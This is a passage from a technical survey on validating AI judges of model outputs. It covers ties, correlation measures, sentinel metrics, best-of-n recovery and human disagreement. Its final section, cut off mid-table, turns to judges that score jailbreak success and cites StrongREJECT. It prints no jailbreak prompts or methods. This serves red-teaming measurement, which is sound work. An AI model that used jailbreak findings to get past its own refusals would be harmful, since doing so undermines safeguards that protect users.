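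Deutsch and colleagues consider it fair to calibrate on the test data because every judge gets the same treatment. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*. Calibration can give a judge with decimal scores almost any number of ties, but it can't remove ties from a judge that gives whole numbers.

To show this, they took MaTESe and GEMBA-MQM, a method that prompts GPT-4 to mark errors, and added random noise to the scores. The noise was too small to reverse the order of any two different scores. They then removed tied or untied pairs from the 2023 Chinese–English data to vary the share of human ties, which was originally 24%. When human ties were rare, the noisy copies did much better than the originals. With no human ties, the noisy GEMBA-MQM would have ranked second and the original second to last.

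Suppose people also tied a share s of the pairs that a judge ties. Leaving all those pairs tied gets a share s of them right, while ordering them at random gets (1 − s)/2 right, so random order is better whenever s is below one third. If s is higher, a slightly wider threshold restores the ties, so the noisy copy scores no worse.

Setting the threshold on separate data doesn't solve the problem. When Perrella and colleagues tried it, judges with decimal scores fell behind if the share of ties differed too much between the two sets. A team comparing a judge that answers from 1 to 5 with one that returns decimals should at least report how many pairs each judge tied and how many the human raters tied.

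All this assumes that when people give two outputs the same score, the outputs are equally good. Deutsch and colleagues trust human ties because experts marked the errors one by one. Gao and colleagues point out that ties on a five-point scale may be less reliable. If so, giving a judge credit for matching those ties rewards it for scoring as coarsely as the five-point scale does.

### Stability is not validity

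The study by Gao and colleagues covers more kinds of text. Its 30 datasets come from six collections of human scores for summaries, translations, stories, dialogue and descriptions of data. Of its 32 judges, 14 are older automatic measures and 18 are combinations of three GPT models with different scales and sampling settings.

They rated the twelve combinations of grouping and correlation coefficient partly by discriminative power, meaning how confidently a measure separates two judges. For each of the 496 pairs of judges, they swapped the two judges' scores on randomly chosen outputs and recomputed the difference between their correlations 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference was at least as large as the original difference. Pooled Pearson had the lowest average p-value, at 0.107, compared with 0.128 for the per-instance average of Pearson and 0.381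 for system-level tau-b.

Pooled Pearson also came first in their split-half test of consistency, though barely ahead of the per-instance average of Pearson.

In their last test, Gao and colleagues averaged up to ten samples per output from each GPT judge, which makes the scores finer by producing more distinct values. Most correlations rose as the scores became finer, but tau-b and the system-level measures hardly changed. Gao and colleagues see this as a weakness of those measures, because they expect agreement to improve until the judge's scores are as fine as the human ones. However, averaging more samples also reduces random error, so the rise on real data can't be attributed to fineness alone. It therefore makes sense for a team to use the same number of samples for every judge it compares.

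The tests of discrimination and consistency only show whether a measure repeats its result. Ranking the judges alphabetically would give the same order on both halves of the data, but it would be worthless. To find out whether a measure gives the right order, we need some judges whose quality we already know.

Perrella and colleagues built such judges, which they call sentinel metrics. They trained three copies of a language model to predict human scores, each from only part of the input. The first received only the source text, the second only the human reference translation, and the third only the translation under evaluation. The first two therefore score a translation without receiving it. The third can detect clumsy or ungrammatical writing, but it can't check whether the meaning is right.

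They entered all three in the 2023 Chinese–English ranking, using Pearson correlation throughout. Judges that were statistically indistinguishable shared a rank.

| Judge | Pooled | Per-system average | Per-instance average |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Source-only sentinel | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| Reference-only sentinel | 5 | 4 | 14 |
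| Lowest rank in the column | 24 | 24 | 14 |

The source-only sentinel beats GPT-4 under two of the three groupings by learning which texts are hard to translate. Sentences that are long or full of names tend to get worse translations, so a judge that gives low scores to any sentence with many names will correlate with human scores across segments, even if it can't tell a good translation from a bad one of the same sentence.

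The formula that splits a pooled correlation into between-segment and within-segment parts shows how high a source-only judge's correlation can be. Such a judge gives every output for a segment the same score, so its pooled correlation is its correlation with the segments' average human scores times √B, where B is the share of human variance that lies between segments. If B is 0.4, a source-only judge that predicted those averages perfectly would have a pooled correlation of 0.63.

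This also explains the stability, because hard sentences turn up in both halves of the data and a judge that has learned to recognise them scores well on each. The estimate is precise and the p-values are small because there are many segments, but neither the stability nor the precision helps someone choose between two translations.

Dilanni and Deutsch found the same pattern in the 2024 English–German data. Ranked by pooled Pearson correlation, the source-only and reference-only sentinels came 13th and 15th of 26, with correlations of 0.262 and 0.246. CometKiwi, which uses both the source and the translation, came 16th with 0.229.

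Real judges may rely on the same shortcuts. XCOMET-Ensemble correlated at 0.75 with the source-only sentinel but only 0.65 with human scores. Perrella and colleagues acknowledge that similar designs and training data probably account for some of this. But XCOMET-Ensemble almost never scored translations over 400 characters long above 0.9, although people had rated many of them perfect or nearly perfect. Such a judge would penalise a system for giving long answers even when the task required them.

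When predicted difficulty is useful, as in finding risky outputs, a team should compare the full judge with a baseline judge that sees only the prompt. If the full judge barely does better, reading the response adds little.

### Correlating the differences

Per-instance averages remove the source-only sentinel's advantage, but they are noisy. Tie-aware accuracy ignores the size of a difference. Dilanni and Deutsch's measure avoids both problems by pooling the score differences within segments and then computing a single Pearson correlation. By definition, it gives the source-only and reference-only sentinels a 0.

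The translation-only sentinel is a harder test, because its scores do vary within a segment. In English–German it ranked 6th of 26 by tie-aware accuracy but 16th by the new measure, and in Japanese–Chinese it fell from 12th to 21st. In English–Spanish it rose from 10th to 7th, but Dilanni and Deutsch consider this change less reliable because so many of the translations were perfect.

How low this sentinel should rank is partly a matter of opinion, since it measures fluency, which people care about. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) treats the balance between fluency and faithfulness to the source as a parameter of the comparison.

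To see what each measure rewards, Dilanni and Deutsch built artificial judges from the human annotations. Each found every error in one category and ignored all the others. Two of the 23 categories show the difference best:

| Category | Errors | Average penalty | Total penalty | Rank by tie-aware accuracy | Rank by correlation of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 1,884 | 0.14 | 262 | 3 | 15 |
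| Output that isn't a translation | 39 | 25 | 975 | 16 | 2 |

Tie-aware accuracy scores the punctuation judge far higher than the judge that catches complete failures. A misplaced comma can break a tie between two otherwise perfect translations, and accuracy gives that broken tie as much weight as a complete failure. Over all categories, the Spearman correlation between a category's average penalty and its judge's score was 0.74 for the new measure and 0.30 for accuracy. The correlation between a category's number of errors and its judge's score was 0.40 for the new measure and 0.66 for accuracy.

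This is a strong argument for the new measure in safety work, where one terrible response matters more than many slightly awkward ones. It also means that the choice of best judge can depend on 39 outputs.

The noise tests show the same sensitivity. Dilanni and Deutsch started with the human scores, treated as the output of a perfect judge, and corrupted them in four ways. They then divided each measure's drop by its drop when the scores were random.

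| Corruption | Result |
|---|---|
| Random noise on every score | Pooled Pearson and the new measure fell least |
| One extreme score | Pooled Pearson and the new measure fell most |
| A bonus for one system | Pooled Pearson and the new measure fell least |
| A random shift for each segment | Only pooled Pearson fell |

A smaller fall is not always better, because a measure that barely reacts when a judge favours one system will not reveal that bias, which is dangerous when the purpose is to compare systems. Dilanni and Deutsch leave that problem to system-level measures. For outliers, they suggest inspecting the data and clipping extreme scores. This is sensible if an extreme score is a mistake, but if it records a real failure, clipping removes the case the team most needs the judge to catch.

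They also used judges that should rank high. WMT had collected two extra rounds of human scores for the 2023 data, and Dilanni and Deutsch entered these as if they were automatic judges. Here are their ranks among 34 judges in English–German:

| Measure | Second round of human scores | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of differences | 1 | 2 |
| Pooled Pearson | 4 | 1 |
| Tie-aware accuracy | 5 | 8 |
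| Per-instance average of Pearson | 9 | 15 |

Pooled Pearson does nearly as well here as the new measure, despite failing the sentinel test. A team that validates its own measure this way therefore needs to check both that it ranks a judge known to be poor below the others and that it ranks extra human annotators above the automatic judges. The second check assumes that these annotators are better than the automatic judges, which is less certain when the annotators are hurried or the models are very strong.

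### What the 2025 translation task adopted

WMT's 2025 task kept the previous year's approach. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, describe two main measures. For single translations, they used tie-aware accuracy with tie calibration, averaged over segments, citing Perrella and colleagues' argument against comparing translations of different sources. To rank systems, they used soft pairwise accuracy, which computes one p-value from the human scores and one from the judge's for each pair of systems, and gives more credit the closer the two p-values are.

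Soft pairwise accuracy gave almost the same scores as counting correctly ordered pairs, but it sorted the judges into 20 statistically distinct groups instead of 10. This greater discriminative power is useful but, as with pooled Pearson, it doesn't show that the judges are in the right order.

The organisers also reduced skew before anyone scored a translation. They chose source texts that a model predicted would be hard, and had people score only the half of the inputs that the systems had translated most differently. Two sentinels took part as baselines. These are average results over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations:

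| Judge | Systems: soft pairwise accuracy | Segments: tie-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| Command A | 0.812 | 0.382 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.509 | 0.193 |

chrF only counts the short strings of characters that a translation shares with the reference, yet it beat every general-purpose language model on segments. Lavie and colleagues call the strength of such simple measures surprising and mention harder texts, longer segments and a wider range of languages as possible causes. They also write that the sentinels ranked low throughout, as they should. But on segments the translation-only sentinel finished above all twelve language models that the organisers had prompted as judges.

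Ties probably explain much of this. The source-only sentinel ties every pair, so its 0.193 is the average share of pairs that people tied. A judge that returned random decimals would correctly order half of the pairs that people did not tie and get about 0.40. Eleven of the twelve language models scored below that. Several of them ranked systems very well, so they can't have been worse than random at telling good translations from bad. More likely, they gave the same whole number to many translations that people had scored differently. Perrella and colleagues found tie calibration unfair in this situation.

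The low segment scores are therefore weak evidence that language models of 2025 could not judge single translations, and even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. The problem with the measure will remain as long as judges answer in whole numbers and human ties are rare.

The task also tested whether judges could detect catastrophic translations, defined as those that people had scored below 10 out of 100. For each judge, the organisers chose the cutoff with the highest F1. In English–Arabic, the best judges reached 0.84 and a second human annotator reached 0.98, but many real judges got only 0.76, the same as the source-only sentinel. This is probably the F1 of flagging every translation, which is 2p / (1 + p) when a proportion p of them are catastrophic. If so, about 61% of the translations were catastrophic, many of them because systems had written standard Arabic instead of the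 Egyptian dialect.

### Items on which people disagree

The studies above treat each human score as the truth. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead sort the items by how much people agree on them. One of their datasets, MNLI, has five human labels per item for whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects agreement for chance.

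| Items | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha, judge and majority | Raw agreement, judge and majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

Overall, the judge appears to agree with people slightly more than people agree with each other. Elangovan and colleagues call this an illusion created by noisy items, because the judge does much worse than people on items with a clear answer.

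A random judge can produce the same illusion. On yes-or-no questions, a judge that flips a coin agrees with any person half the time. If two people disagree on more than half of the items, this judge agrees with each of them more often than they agree with each other.

The warning is sound, but the table exaggerates the gap between the judge and people on clear items. Alpha among people is 1.00 there only because items were included only if all the annotators agreed. A sixth annotator would sometimes disagree too, so the fair comparison is between the judge and someone whose labels weren't used to sort the items. On the disputed items, the comparison favors the judge, because the judge is compared with the majority label while people are compared with one another's individual labels.

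The most useful figure is the judge's raw agreement with the human label on items where all the human labels agreed. It was 89%, so the judge was almost certainly wrong on about one clear question in nine. On SNLI, a similar dataset, the error rate was one in five. These error rates come from a 2024 model with prompts that Elangovan and colleagues had not tuned for it, but any team with several labels per item can compute the same figure for its own judge.

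Sorting the summaries by expert agreement also showed that ties affect the correlation. On summaries where all three experts agreed exactly on relevance, Sonnet's Spearman correlation with the experts was 0.49 using the median of its 20 sampled scores and 0.60 using the mean. Three equal scores have the same mean and median, so the human scores did not change and the whole gain comes from the judge's finer scores, which have fewer ties. A validation report should therefore state how it combined repeated samples.

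For tasks where people may reasonably differ, Elangovan and colleagues propose to compare distributions instead of single scores. They group the items by median human score, and within each group compare the spread of all human ratings with the spread of all the judge's ratings:

binned divergence = Σ (share of items in group r) × JS(human ratings in r, judge ratings in r)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Charts of the same groups showed that Mistral Large never gave a summary a 1 for coherence and almost never gave a 5, although the median human score was 5 for over 24% of the summaries. This pattern can't be inferred from its alpha of 0.49.

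The measure can miss errors on individual items if they balance out within a group, as Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge. Skewed labels cause a further problem, because each group counts in proportion to its size. If 80% of items have a median of 5, the result mostly reflects how the judge scores good outputs. Giving each group equal weight would fix this, but the result would then depend more on the few items in the rare groups.

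Their data on preferences between chatbots include 26 comparisons between Alpaca 13B and GPT-3.5. The human annotators were unanimous in every comparison and preferred GPT-3.5 in 24. Sonnet, acting as the judge, chose GPT-3.5 in all 26, as a constant judge would. Its raw agreement with the annotators was 92%, but its alpha was −0.02.

Elangovan and colleagues argue that when one model wins this clearly, agreement on the few exceptions may not matter, and that Randolph's kappa, which assumes every label is equally likely by chance, is then a better fit. Sonnet scores 0.85 on this measure. Randolph's kappa is reasonable if the only question is which chatbot wins, but a judge that answered "GPT-3.5" all 26 times without reading the answers would also score 0.85.

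## Experiments that test a judge on the decision it will make

A team that knows what decision a judge will be used for can test the judge by letting it make that decision and measuring the outcome. The result reflects everything that affects the decision, including how ties are broken and how similar the options are.

### Picking the best of four answers

Landesberg tested GPT-5 as a judge picking the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Two answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model given the same instructions both times, one from that model given different instructions, and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, and the judge picked the answer with the highest score, breaking ties at random. The dataset also included a reference score between 0 and 1 for each answer, which Landesberg takes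 as given.

Top-choice accuracy is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the answer with the highest reference score. Recovery also takes into account how much better one answer is than another:

recovery = (average reference score of the judge's choices − average of random choices) / (average of the best answers − average of random choices)

Suppose four answers have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice gets 0.74 on average. A judge that scores all four the same therefore has a recovery of 0, and one that picks the second-best answer does slightly worse than random.

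GPT-5's recovery was 21.0% (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%), and its top-choice accuracy was 31.6%, against 25% for a random choice. Its pooled correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, a level that Landesberg says often persuades teams that a judge is safe to optimise against, but its within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so the pooled correlation mostly reflected agreement about which prompts had received good answers.

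Recovery suits skewed labels because a prompt whose answers all have the same reference score adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator, whereas the correlation for that prompt would be undefined. Top-choice accuracy handles ties less well because it breaks them at random, so even a judge that copied the reference scores would sometimes pick a different answer from the one counted as best.

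### How correlation relates to recovery

Recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, r, if the judge and reference scores for each prompt follow a joint normal distribution, with the same spread for every prompt and no ties. The highest of four judge scores is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the reference score of that answer is on average r × 1.03 standard deviations above its own mean. The highest of the four reference scores is on average 1.03 standard deviations above that mean. Recovery is the ratio of these two gains, which is r.

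Landesberg also ran five other judges on 500 of the prompts, and their results come close to this rule:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Pooled correlation overstates how useful all five judges would be. But it ranks them in the same order as recovery does, so a team using it to choose among them would have picked the right one. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against using pooled correlation to decide whether a judge is good enough than against using it to choose between judges.

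The rule is only approximate. On RewardBench 2, another set of prompts with four answers each, a within-prompt correlation of 0.63 came with a recovery of 87%. When GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores, GPT-4.1-nano had a correlation of 0.29 but a recovery of 2%. The two measures can differ this much because a correlation averages over all the answers, while recovery depends on the ones the judge ranks highest.

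The reference scores are a weak point of the main test, because a judge that shares their biases would look better than it is. Landesberg repeated the analysis on 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, using whether each answer was correct as the reference. The pooled correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 30%. The two correlations were closer than in the main test because only 30% of the variance in correctness was between problems.

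The main experiment is also limited because it used answers from different models, while teams often draw several answers from one model and keep the best. In a pilot of that kind, with GPT-5.2 as the reference, GPT-4.1-mini had a pooled correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 2.2%. But the pilot had only 24 prompts. Judging by the precision of the main experiment, its margin of error would be around 32 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a judge being useless or as good as GPT-5 was in the main experiment.

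### Higher correlations without better choices

The dataset also had a fifth answer to each prompt, which a model had made deliberately unhelpful. Including these answers raised GPT-5's pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%. Both rose because the added comparisons were easier, not because the judge got better at telling the original four answers apart. Excluding ties, GPT-5 correctly ordered 98% of the pairs that included an unhelpful answer.

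A decision test can therefore mislead as badly as a correlation if its options are unrealistic. A team that will use a judge to choose among four good answers should test it on sets of four good answers, even though the results will look worse.

Landesberg also recalibrated each judge's scores by fitting a curve that mapped them to reference scores without changing their order. This raised the pooled correlation by about 23% on average, but recovery barely changed (−0.3 points), because a curve that preserves the order can't change which answer comes first except by creating or removing ties. Such a curve can still help a team that reports average quality.

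When the adjustment also used the length of each answer, pooled correlation rose by 38% on average and recovery rose by 2.6 points, but the judges ordered a smaller share of untied pairs correctly. Length broke many ties, but not always in favour of the better answer.

### Ties and head-to-head comparison

GPT-5 could give any of 101 scores but used only about 20. It gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs from the same prompt, compared with 16% for the reference scores. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score, so the final choice usually depended partly on chance.

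A tie can mean that the judge can't tell two answers apart, or that its scores are too coarse to show a difference it can detect. To find out which, Landesberg had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly, with ties allowed, and checked the results against the scores it gave the same answers separately.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct choices, counting a tie as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
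| Recovery (best of two) | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Scoring the answers separately produced ties in 3,662 pairs where one answer had a higher reference score. In direct comparison, GPT-5 made a choice in 98% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could detect many differences that separate scoring had missed. Five hundred of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which inflates recovery. These pairs probably don't explain the gap between the methods, because they are easy for both.

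The gain may not carry over to a choice among four answers. In one test, Landesberg combined whatever comparisons were available for 3,741 prompts into a ranking of the four answers, and recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%. But almost none of the prompts had all six possible comparisons. A stricter test ran all six for every prompt, and here comparison did worse than separate scoring:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, all six comparisons |
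|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens, the units of text in which providers measure usage. These samples are too small to show that comparison is worse in general. GPT-5's 79.8% is also so far above its 21.0% in the main benchmark that the two tests were almost certainly not equally difficult. The results do show, however, that a method that works on pairs won't necessarily work on larger groups.

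Landesberg also tested whether coarse scores were the cause by sorting GPT-5's scores into 20 bins. Correlation, ties and recovery barely changed, and the paper concludes that coarseness isn't the whole explanation. This is weak evidence because the scores already took only about 20 values, so binning them again could change little. Making the scores finer would have been a better test.

### Using the judge's whole score distribution

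Many judges can provide finer scores without extra model calls. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every score it could give. Normally the judge reports only the most likely one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared this with averaging all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*.

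Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and another answer a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the averages are 8.4 and 7.6.

Wang and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on two collections of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be preferred. The average was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. On RewardBench, with 2,985 pairs and a scale from 1 to 9, two of the models did as follows when they scored each answer separately without writing out their reasoning:

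| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the most likely score | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Accuracy with the average | 88.0% | 79.3% |
| Pairs tied by the most likely score | 17% | 35% |
| Accuracy of the average on those pairs | 72% | 69% |

Breaking ties accounts for nearly all of the improvement. A tie counts as half a correct answer, so breaking ties on 17% of the pairs and getting 72% of those right adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points. GPT-4o's total gain was 4.0 points. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points.

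Asking for scores on a longer scale reduces ties less reliably. When Wang and colleagues extended the scale to 99 points, the share of pairs tied on GPT-4o's most likely score rose slightly, from 17% to 20%, while the share for Llama fell from 35% to 24%. A model may use only a few of the available scores, as GPT-5 did in the best-of-four test.

Asking the judge to reason first can remove much of the benefit of averaging over its score distribution, because the model then puts most of its probability on one score. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers separately, reasoning cut the average standard deviation of the distribution from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. Judges using the average were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. Newer models trained to reason before they answer may behave differently.

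A team whose provider doesn't reveal the probabilities can approximate the average by asking for several scores and averaging them. This can break ties, but it improves accuracy only to the extent that the judge can tell the answers apart. When Landesberg averaged five GPT-5 scores per answer on 500 prompts, the share of prompts with a tie at the top fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

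Finer scores can lower a judge's Spearman correlation with human labels when many of those labels are tied. A team that validates its judge only by Spearman correlation might therefore reject a scoring method that leads to better choices.

### Ranking whole systems

When a judge is used to compare systems instead of single answers, the outcome to check is its ranking of the systems. *JuStRank*, by Gera and colleagues (2024), was an early large test of 48 judges in this role. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) fixed its hypotheses and thresholds in advance. It had five judges each decide about 4,000 head-to-head comparisons between nine systems, then checked their verdicts and the resulting rankings against human votes.

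Median kappa between the judges' verdicts and the human votes was 0.217, far below the study's threshold of 0.6. The median Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.667, below a threshold of 0.8. Rankings can be much more accurate than single verdicts because errors in thousands of battles partly cancel, as long as the errors don't consistently favour particular systems.

Ranking nine systems means ordering 36 pairs. Two judges each reversed two pairs, for a tau of 0.889, and two each reversed six, for a tau of 0.667. The fifth reversed 15, for a tau of 0.167. Random rankings of nine systems have an expected tau of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.27, so the fifth judge's ranking was hardly distinguishable from a random one.

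Price and size did not predict quality. The two cheap judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, agreed with the human votes better than two larger Anthropic models did, on both verdicts and rankings. A majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.778, lower than the taus of the best single judges. Shared biases could explain that, but *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* notes that nine systems are too few to distinguish systematic from random disagreement using the rankings alone.

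The choice of systems matters when testing a judge's rankings, as much as the choice of answers does in a best-of-four test. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which discusses judges of search results, warns that adding systems of widely varying quality raises the correlation between rankings even if the judge can't separate the best ones. Developers usually need to compare a few strong systems, or two versions of one system, and a high tau over a set that includes several weak systems is little evidence that a judge can do this.

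### When more than one label is acceptable

Some outputs have no single correct label. One reader may find a joke toxic and another harmless, and a careful reader may think either label is defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects the choice of a judge in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They distinguish a forced choice, where a rater must pick one label, from a response set, where the rater marks every label that seems reasonable.

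Suppose people consider 60 of 100 replies clearly harmless and think the other 40 could reasonably be called either toxic or harmless. If they have to choose one label, they call those 40 harmless. Judge P calls them toxic when it has to choose, but marks both labels when allowed to, as people do. Judge Q marks all 100 as harmless only, even when it can mark both labels. On forced choices, Q agrees with people on all 100 replies and P on only 60. But if a platform wants to filter out replies that at least half of people think could reasonably be called toxic, P finds exactly those 40 and Q finds none.

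To measure how often this matters, Guerdan and colleagues used 11 rating tasks, such as judging the fluency of a summary or whether one sentence follows from another. For each of eight language models, they collected ten forced choices and ten response sets per item. They then selected the best judge according to each of several agreement measures and checked how it did at two jobs:

- In content filtering, the judge decides which outputs to block. The result is the share of outputs on which it makes the same decision as people.
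- In prevalence estimation, it estimates how many outputs have some property. The result is the difference between its estimate and the one based on people's ratings.

Which judge ranked first often depended on the measure. For the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one measure of the distance between the distributions of forced choices, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated prevalence (the share of fluent summaries) most accurately. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo increased the error in that estimate by 28 percentage points. For one of the sentence tasks, however, the judge with the highest Cohen's kappa also estimated prevalence most accurately.

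Selecting a judge by raw agreement, kappa or similar measures of forced choices could lead to a worse judge even when people who chose the negative label would rarely have also accepted the positive one. The best results came from a mean squared error computed on response sets. For each label, this metric squares the difference between the share of people who would accept the label and the share of the judge's response sets that include it. The final version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), tested nine models and found that standard methods selected judges up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

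Two features of the experiment probably favour this measure. The datasets contained only forced choices by people, so Guerdan and colleagues had to model the human response sets. They assumed that a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one with the same probability for every item in a task, and repeated the analysis for a range of probabilities. They also used response sets to define success in both jobs, which favours any measure based on them. A team whose policy depends on a single forced choice wouldn't necessarily see the same benefit.

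Skewed labels are a problem here too. The filtering result is plain accuracy, so a judge that blocks nothing scores well when people would block few outputs. A team therefore still has to choose how to score the decision, and for a filter it should count missed cases and false alarms separately.

### What a decision test costs

A test of best-of-four choices needs four reference scores per prompt. Landesberg checked how far that cost could be reduced by estimating recovery from a random part of the 5,000 prompts:

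| Share of prompts with reference scores | Recovery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.0% | 18.8–23.2% |
| 25% | 22.2% | 18.1–26.2% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 17.3–29.1% |

Even the smallest sample would require scoring about 2,000 answers, and its margin of error would be six points. That is small enough to show that this judge is better than chance and far from perfect, but too large to separate two judges whose recoveries differ by a few points. With 2,000 independent responses, the margin of error for a pooled correlation of 0.47 would be only about 0.03.

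When labels are skewed, a team needs more of them, because a prompt whose answers all get the same score can't be used to test the judge's choices. The team could label only prompts whose answers look different, but it would then be testing the judge on prompts with unusually varied answers.

Response sets take raters more effort than forced choices, but a team may not need many of them. Guerdan and colleagues found that 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to adjust the remaining forced choices, and the results were almost the same as with response sets for every item. But in their experiment the 100 items came from the same model of human behaviour that the adjustment assumed, so real raters may be harder to adjust for.

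A team can also use its labels to replace some of the judge's decisions, with a person or a better judge choosing the answer on those prompts. In a test on 500 prompts, Landesberg replaced GPT-5's choice with the best answer on a quarter of them. Picking those prompts at random gave an average reference score of 0.798, while the best possible selection would have given 0.836. Picking the prompts where GPT-5's top two scores were closest gave 0.800, hardly better than random, because those scores were nearly always tied. Asking GPT-5 for a 95% interval around each score and picking the prompts with the widest intervals gave 0.808, about a quarter of the possible gain over random selection. The intervals helped even though they contained the reference score only 74% of the time.

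## How judges are validated in practice

Rao and Callison-Burch audited 24 papers on language-model judges. Fourteen date from 2023 and none from 2026, so the audit describes earlier practice more than current practice.

### What the papers reported and left out

Eleven of the papers mainly concern graded scores, seven concern comparisons between outputs and three concern yes-or-no verdicts. The rest study panels of judges or mix several kinds of label. The choice of measure mostly depends on the kind of output the judge produces. Rao and Callison-Burch single out JUDGE-BENCH as a good example because it uses kappa for datasets with categories and Spearman correlation for those with graded scores.

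The papers rarely explain how they treated judge outputs that fit none of the expected answers, such as ties, refusals, unreadable text or statements that the judge lacks the information to decide. Some researchers drop these cases and others count them as one of the valid labels, but hardly any present this as a deliberate choice. Rao and Callison-Burch give no count, so it is hard to say exactly how common the omission is.

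When labels are skewed, how a team counts "cannot assess" answers can determine the result. Suppose ten of 100 responses are bad, and a judge catches two of them and answers "cannot assess" for the other eight. Its true-positive rate is 1.0 if the team drops those eight and 0.2 if the team counts them as misses.

Rao and Callison-Burch end with a checklist of eleven practices. Its main points are that a validation report should give:

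- the kind of output the judge produces, because the choice of measure depends on it;
- the treatment of ties, invalid outputs and "cannot assess" answers, and how often each occurred;
- the share of items on which the judge and people both gave a verdict, next to any figure that leaves out the rest;
- kappa alongside accuracy;
- the full confusion table, or at least precision and the true-positive rate;
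- the level of averaging, such as all verdicts together or one criterion at a time;
- the cost of each kind of disagreement, if there are three or more classes.

Two judges' kappas of 0.7 aren't comparable if one judge abstained on 5% of the items and the other on 40%. Rao and Callison-Burch add that a change in the abstention rate is often the first visible sign that the prompt is unstable or the inputs have changed.

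The checklist works best for yes-or-no verdicts, where readers can get the class sizes and most other measures from the confusion table. It is less useful for graded scores, although they were the largest group in the audit. It has no item for the distribution of the human scores, the result of a constant judge or a confidence interval. The checklist also warns against reporting several equivalent correlations, but this mistake may be rare, since the audit lists no paper that made it on yes-or-no verdicts.

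Individual cases make it easier to see what a measure can reveal or hide, but they can't show how often this happens, because researchers are probably more likely to publish a validation that went well, and companies keep many of theirs private. None of the teams below repeated a decision with a judge chosen by a different measure, so we can't tell whether another measure would have led to a better one. Some of the counts below are reconstructed from rounded rates, which often fit only one confusion table when the golden set is small.

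### Four figures for a jailbreak judge

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argued that many papers exaggerated how well their jailbreaks worked, partly because their judges counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, scores a response from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be to an attacker. One version gives a general-purpose model a rubric, and the other uses a small model trained for the task.

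Five people scored each of 1,361 responses, and Souly and colleagues took the median. The responses came from 17 jailbreak methods and four models. One of the models had no safety training, and Souly and colleagues added it because few of the jailbreaks worked on the other three. These are the results for six of the nine judges they compared:

| Judge | Bias | MAE, all responses | MAE, human score above 0 | Spearman over methods |
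|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.394 |
| PAIR | +0.152 | 0.205 | 0.224 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI moderation API | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.819 |
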